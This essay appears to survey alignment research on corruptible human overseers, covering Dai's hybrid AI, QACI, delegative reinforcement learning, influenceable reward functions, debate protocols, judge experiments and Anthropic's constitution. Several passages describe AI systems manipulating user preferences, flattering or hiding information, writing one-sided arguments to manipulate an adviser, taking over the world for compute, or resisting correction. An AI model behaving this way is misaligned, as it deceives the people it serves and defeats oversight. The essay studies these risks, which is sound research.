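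Christiano answered that idealised humans can choose whatever experiences they think are best for reaching correct views, while real people have to take what technology and competition bring them. Dai agreed, adding that idealised humans can broaden their experience once they have found a safe way to do so. Shah withdrew the objection. He had thought the purpose was to keep people away from corrupting experiences altogether, rather than to let them wait until they were ready.

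A smaller version of the objection remains. Shah pointed out that an idealised human might decline to be waterboarded even if the experience mattered for deciding what should happen to real people. Someone free to choose their experiences can avoid painful ones, which may be the ones they most need in order to judge other people's suffering.

Nesov had a different complaint, about the word "idealised", and preferred "abstract humans" or "models of humans". He argued that such people are usually *worse* than real ones, leaving aside the resources needed to run them. They may be inaccurate predictions of what a person would do, or may stay sane for only an hour of continuous running. They are useful because designers can put them in situations no real person could be in, such as an infinite tree of consultations. They behave better because of their surroundings, and would be as vulnerable as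 anyone else elsewhere.

He also thought that using rough models could help, since they take less computing power than perfect ones. If the first models are good enough, they could design better models and environments for their successors, so the early errors would not affect the final result. This resembles Christiano's hope that a roughly corrigible AI will improve itself, and it depends on the same assumption that the starting point is close enough.

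Christiano himself named two ways in which idealising people might unavoidably distort their judgement. Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, had pointed out that idealised humans might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. Dai had pointed out that they might be selfish. If people's values on reflection include some concern for themselves, an emulation of Alice may want the AI to benefit the emulation, leaving nothing for the Alice who still lives in the physical world.

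In a later version of indirect normativity, Christiano tried to avoid relying on strange hypothetical people by defining the goal through humans living in the real world under their AI's protection. These humans say what they want for their own future and can pass decisions on to wiser successors. Ideally, none of them would have reason to think that they existed only to define an AI's goal. But the AI would still have to consider many possible futures, and Christiano saw that people in those futures could again act selfishly. People in one imagined future might realise that their AI made a bad mistake early on. If they report it, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist, so they may claim to be satisfied. Christiano wrote that it was not clear how to handle this.

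### Corrigible to an idealised human

Christiano did not think Dai's worries required giving up corrigibility. He argued that an AI can be corrigible to anyone, and that these worries suggest only that real-world humans may be the wrong choice. The AI could instead be corrigible to an idealised human, or to a human in some safe environment. Dai asked whether iterated amplification could produce such an AI, and Christiano said yes but did not explain how.

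This scheme differs less from Dai's hybrid than it first appears. The idealised humans are not present to inspect the AI or switch it off, so the AI has to estimate when they would want to correct it. If it misunderstands them, those estimates would be affected too. The advantage is that the AI would try to keep these imaginary overseers informed and in control, so it need not treat its first estimate of their values as final.

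Dai thought that even idealised humans may not be perfectly safe. He also thought that corrigibility conflicts with transparency between AIs, making it harder for them to cooperate. Presumably an AI with a fixed, visible goal can show other AIs what it will do, while one that defers to somebody's future decisions can show them less. For these reasons he thought that an AI that understood philosophy for itself might be even safer.

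### An AI that does philosophy itself

Dai's most ambitious option is to work out what "doing philosophy" is, then program or teach an AI to do it. The AI would then work out for itself what it means for a person to have true values, and how to learn them from people who may be confused or corrupted. Dai called the approach *white-box* metaphilosophy because researchers would understand the reasoning they put into the AI, which they would not if they trained it to imitate philosophers.

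If such an AI were asked whether a player may switch off a game full of seemingly sentient creatures, it would investigate the question, so it would not have to rely on an overseer's instinct or predict an emulation's verdict. Dai thought this approach relied less on humans being safe than any other way an AI might learn from them what is good.

Shah was pessimistic because people have spent thousands of years trying to work out what is good without reaching much consensus. He thought it would be very hard to build an AI that outperforms all that effort and gets everything right. Dai replied that this effort is a tiny fraction of the computation that the universe could do. He added that researchers would have to explain the activity of philosophy, rather than work out what is good themselves. Few people have tried to do this, so he thought there was a reasonable chance that the problem is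 tractable. He also thought this approach might be the only way to solve human safety problems fully.

The shortage of past attempts is a good reason to try, but weak evidence that trying will succeed. Researchers would also have to recognise a correct account of philosophy when they found one, using the same philosophical judgement that Dai distrusts. Dai also doubted there would be time to develop any of these ideas safely before somebody built an AI that was unaligned, or aligned but unsafe.

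### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Tamsin Leake, founder of the research organisation Orthogonal, made the most detailed later attempt at a goal of this kind. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* describes this attempt, *question-answer counterfactual intervals* (QACI).

Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a very large random file and shows it to a user, who has about a week to reply. The file is just noise, but the AI's goal depends on what the user would have written if the file had contained a question. The first imagined question is fixed in advance and asks for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The user can answer with notes, which become the question for another imagined run of the same week, and so on until a reply contains a finished mathematical formula. The AI then looks for an action that this formula scores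 highly.

A chain of 1,000 such weeks would contain about 19 years of thought, yet no version of the user would live through more than one. The user stays in familiar surroundings, as Dai wanted. The AI can't manipulate the answers, because the week is over before the AI starts and the AI writes none of the questions. Leake accepts that the scheme fixes the user's values at one moment, but argues that a reasonable user would ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting and changing their minds.

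One speaker in the dialogue asks what happens if strange ideas spread along the chain, or if a truck hits the user during one of the weeks. Leake proposes running many chains that check each other. This protects well against accidents but less well against bad ideas, because every chain consists of the same person with the same weaknesses. The same speaker also worries that users might go mad on realising that they exist only in an AI's hypothesis. The reply, which nobody has tested, is that some people understand the situation well enough to act correctly anyway.

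The scheme also needs a mathematical way to identify one file on one computer. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, consider every universe that a computer could simulate and search for programs that can find the file there and replace it with another. Simpler and faster programs get more weight. Another AI might try to plant forged answers for the search to find, so each real answer carries a signature of 2^31 bits, about 268 megabytes, and the search favours the earliest match.

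In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, Leake, writing as carado (May 2023), called QACI the organisation's best candidate for a goal that would lead to good worlds. Leake and Persson believed their formalisation had most of the critical details, but they had not settled how to combine the scoring formulas from different candidate locations and marked both of their options "maybe". They also assumed an AI that is good at finding high-scoring actions. Leake's list of remaining work includes protecting the scheme against forgeries by alien superintelligences and against someone launching an unaligned AI during one of the imagined weeks.

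QACI also depends on strict containment. The AI's only goal is to find a high-scoring action, and Leake writes that it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power if it could. Its designers would have to seal it off so that it could affect the outside world only through its one chosen action. A reader of the dialogue added that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked. Under Dai's hybrid, a weaker AI could still do something useful, because it can begin by learning from the people around it.

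## Can oversight be designed to work with corruptible or mistaken people?

Christiano's security amplification protects overseers by limiting what they read, and Dai's hybrid AI resists real people for the sake of idealised ones. Other researchers keep ordinary people in charge, specify which mistakes those people might make, and look for an oversight method that works despite those mistakes. Each method they have found tolerates one kind of human failure but depends on people being reliable in some other way.

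### Asking an adviser before taking a risk

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which is dangerous when an error is permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one world, an agent earns one point per round as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it earns nothing from then on. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot safely find out, so no algorithm does well in both. Kosoy calls the state with no way back a *trap*, and algorithms that explore at random eventually fall into every trap they encounter.

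Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to a human adviser. It then watches the adviser act, and learns both how the world works and what the adviser is willing to do. It keeps a list of hypotheses about both, and drops those that become too improbable. Before it acts alone, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates to the adviser.

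The adviser can be bad at the task, as long as they avoid traps and have some small chance of choosing the best long-term action. With such an adviser, the agent's performance approaches the best possible as its planning horizon grows, and it seldom has to delegate a decision to them. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's upper bound on the average loss per round falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

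Kosoy had allowed for a worse failure in an October 2017 forum post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. In a *corrupt* state, neither the adviser nor the reward signal is reliable. For example, something may have scrambled the adviser's brain, and they now give high rewards for anything. The agent treats such a state as a trap and gives it no value, so the high rewards do not attract it. Commenting on Dai's argument in 2018, Kosoy described critical failures of judgement in incomprehensible situations as a special case of corrupt states.

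But the agent learns which states to avoid from the adviser, so an uncorrupted adviser must avoid becoming corrupted. People often fail to do this, for example when they acquire an addiction. The 2017 post calls the requirement unrealistic for humans, and notes that it rules out using the AI to prevent catastrophes that the adviser could not prevent alone. Kosoy later allowed for a small chance that the adviser goes wrong. She also planned to replace the sharp distinction between corrupt and uncorrupted states with a limit on how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the adviser's, which might cover values that drift gradually. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* pointed out that one of her later schemes still needs people who can accurately estimate their chances of success.

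An adviser who acts sensibly alone may not do so when working with an AI. One critic imagined an agent handing control to the adviser while building a nuclear reactor that the adviser did not understand. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning and carry out complicated plans only after explaining them in it. An agent limited to what the adviser might do would then have to write such explanations too. She accepted that this was not enough to prevent manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it. She hoped to strengthen the scheme with debate between AIs.

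### When the AI can change what people want

Kosoy's agent has a known goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is about what an AI's goal should be if its actions change the person who judges it. The model uses θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The same person may therefore score the same event differently in different states, and the designers have to choose which state's score to use.

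Suppose a user does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it changes his preferences, and he scores each later one at +100. His scores add up to zero after two rounds and are positive in total from the third onwards. An AI that maximises the sum of his scores, each counted as he gives it, will therefore change his preferences if it plans at least three rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective.

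They compare eight possible objectives, and each has a serious flaw:

| Whose judgement the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI gains from any influence that leaves the person satisfied afterwards |
| The person at the start | The AI locks in old preferences, or satisfies them at the later person's expense |
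| The person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help the person improve on that development, and may still gain from influence |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The AI can often do nothing at all |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and still gains from quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designers choose | The designers may choose badly, and the AI may still move the person away from that version |
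| Every version the person could become | The AI can often do nothing at all |

People rate a chatbot's answer after it has affected them, so training on their ratings resembles training the chatbot to please the person as they are after the conversation. This gives it an incentive to flatter them or hide information. Serving the person as they were before the conversation avoids that incentive, but can hold them to goals they later regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to hate, then keeps him there.

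The designers could choose an idealised version of the person, as in Dai's hybrid. The poet's problem can still arise, because the outcome this version rates highest may require changing the actual person into somebody else.

The last row is a proposal by Carroll and colleagues, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would like the result at least as much as inaction. In the conspiracy example, only inaction passes, because the original user objects to being shown the theories. The rule also gives a corrupted version of a person the same veto as a sane one. The mathematics doesn't distinguish between them, since the numbers in the conspiracy example could also describe a student who dislikes music lessons until they have learned to play. Designers still need to know which changes are legitimate, and the model already assumes that they know every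 θ and how the AI's actions affect it.

Later work has tried to supply that missing judgement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, so designers must understand what caused each change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that AI will inevitably influence what people want and that designers should govern this influence. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These aims are sensible, but people can also reflect on a persuasive false argument and endorse it.

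### Debate and the human oracle

In *debate*, two AIs argue for competing answers before a human judge. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes it as a promising way to amplify human judgement on increasingly complex tasks. Suppose checking a long report means splitting it into ten questions, splitting each of those into ten, and so on for six rounds. Without debate, somebody would have to answer a million small questions. In a debate, one AI answers the first ten, the other picks the answer it thinks is wrong, and they split only that question further. After six rounds, the human judges a single small question.

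Theorists describe the full check as a machine, M, that consults a human oracle, H. H stands for the people who answer the small questions, and it may answer the same question differently at different times. Debate is a shortcut to the answer M would have reached, so the argument for its safety depends on the claim that "M(H) is safe", meaning that M's result would be safe if M ran in full using real people's answers, including their mistakes.

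*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this demands a lot of M. Random mistakes are manageable because a majority vote can correct them. If people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 78% of the time, and the majority of 101 more than 99.99% of the time. But if the question is misleading and people answer it correctly only 30% of the time, the majority of three is right about 22% of the time, and the majority of 101 almost never.

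M has to ask different questions to avoid a systematic error like this. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the odds were identical. M could ask about both rates and notice the conflict, but only because psychologists have already found this error.

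### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Hilton and Irving look for a protocol that works when nobody knows where the errors are, provided there are not too many. They assume H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a probability distribution μ.

One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Under the new rule, Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and may replace the human's answers to them with any answers he likes. Alice wins only if her argument still holds with the replaced answers.

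The rule works because Bob could use his changes to correct every answer that people get wrong. If the correct answers would expose Alice's claim as false, she loses. For example, suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice needs five particular answers to be right, Bob can defeat her by changing one. If she relies on a majority among 21 different questions, all answered in her favour, he would have to change eleven, so she wins. The drawback is that Alice also loses when her claim is true but she has no argument for it that would survive Bob's changes.

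The result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving was less sure about realistic debaters, which can choose only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently. Bob's set may also be too large to write down, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff decides whether Bob may replace each answer, and returning him to his saved state each time keeps his decisions consistent. The designers test him on questions drawn from μ to check that he does not reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

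Choosing μ is a harder problem. It could describe the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. The judge would then always be wrong, even though the assumption about ordinary questions was true. Designers can instead observe the debaters' own questions and measure errors on those. But those questions may be unlike anything people have answered before, and the designers would have to assume that people answer them well, which is the same problem of distributional shift that Dai raised.

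Dai asked in the comments how to measure ε for questions whose true answers are unknown. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers for comparison. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until the AI stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much caution still allows the AI to make progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

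Dai also suspected that Bob would be too powerful. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, in which the debaters have an oracle that answers such questions. Bob could replace every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. If hard philosophical questions are like this, Alice can never win debates about them, and the protocol is safe but useless for those questions.

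In another exchange with Dai, Irving argued that a debate that can't answer a question might still partly succeed by showing that the question lies outside the range where people's theories are reliable. He compared this to physicists knowing the range of conditions in which they had tested Newton's theory before they had a better one. Dai doubted that anyone could define such a range for philosophical theories, and he thought people who accept a wrong philosophical argument are hard to talk out of it. Irving agreed that doing without the best answers would be disastrous if, for example, success in a contest between AIs depended on them.

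Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, wanted a more detailed theory of human error. He argued that tired people make mostly random mistakes, whereas manipulation can produce predictable mistakes in one direction. The forum proposal *Can we trust the judge?* would add a third AI to the debate to flag claims likely to exploit the judge's biases.

### How human judges do in practice

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom on 48 two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial estimate and then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions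 about what to look into.

The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without any research.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the answer, and one wrote that "more often than not, AI is correct". For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the right answer. Adding more participants would not have removed this bias, because the same wrong answer biased them all toward the same mistake.

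The team's earlier experiment with 192 people came a little closer to testing debate. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could question it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a short argument for each side were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The team also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with a language model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, accuracy was highest when people did not converse with the model. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they did not. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it offers no protection once the model knows more than the person about everything.

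These experiments used old models, non-experts and very simple methods, so they provide little evidence about a full debate between AIs. Other researchers have found that debate helps judges more than a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges more than a leading model arguing for whichever answer it preferred.

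### Training can favour the mistakes people miss

Nobody had trained GPT-4 to get wrong answers past these judges, but training on human approval could accidentally teach a model to do so. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to align their successors. It argues that even if the agents are not secretly sabotaging the work, their research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe.

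Training discourages the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose the agents' work contains 80 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training eliminates every mistake they catch, 8 obvious and 18 subtle mistakes remain. The reviewers caught 74% of the original mistakes but would catch only about 35% of those that remain. The research has improved, but its remaining mistakes are harder to find. A value of ε measured on ordinary research could therefore be much too low for research that training has shaped to pass review.

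Reviewers may also make mistakes when combining sound studies. If ten studies each independently have a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion, but if they all depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is one in ten. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not notice this.

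Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle safety assessments. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence. Some of the smaller questions also remain hard to judge, such as how much people can learn about one model from an experiment on another. In most sciences, later experiments can expose an earlier mistake, but people may discover a mistake in a safety assessment only after they have released a dangerous AI.

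### Anthropic's choice to put oversight first

AI companies have to decide how their models should treat human overseers before anyone has solved these problems. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution generally ranks not undermining appropriate human oversight above Claude's other aims, including ethics, because Claude's values may be flawed.

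Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or escape their control. If someone steals the model, or Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not resist retraining or shutdown. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

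The case for this policy is that people cannot yet verify an AI's values. A model that resists whenever it thinks its overseers are corrupt will also resist when the model itself is at fault. Suppose that one in 100 attempts to correct a model comes from corrupted overseers, and that the model correctly judges 95% of both corrupt and legitimate attempts. About 84% of the corrections it resists would then be legitimate. A mistaken refusal to help does less damage, because people can still retrain the model.

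The case against deferring to legitimate overseers is that they can still be wrong. The provisions in Claude's constitution for theft and extreme misconduct do not cover people who follow every procedure but whose values have gradually become corrupted, perhaps through their conversations with AI. Claude could refuse their worst requests, but they could retrain it to stop refusing. The constitution accepts that a model that never resists its overseers will not resist even when resisting would be right.

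Becoming passive, like inaction in the model by Carroll and colleagues, avoids further harm but does not help corrupted people recover. Dai's hybrid AI could keep working on their behalf, but it would also resist its designers' attempts to correct its goal.
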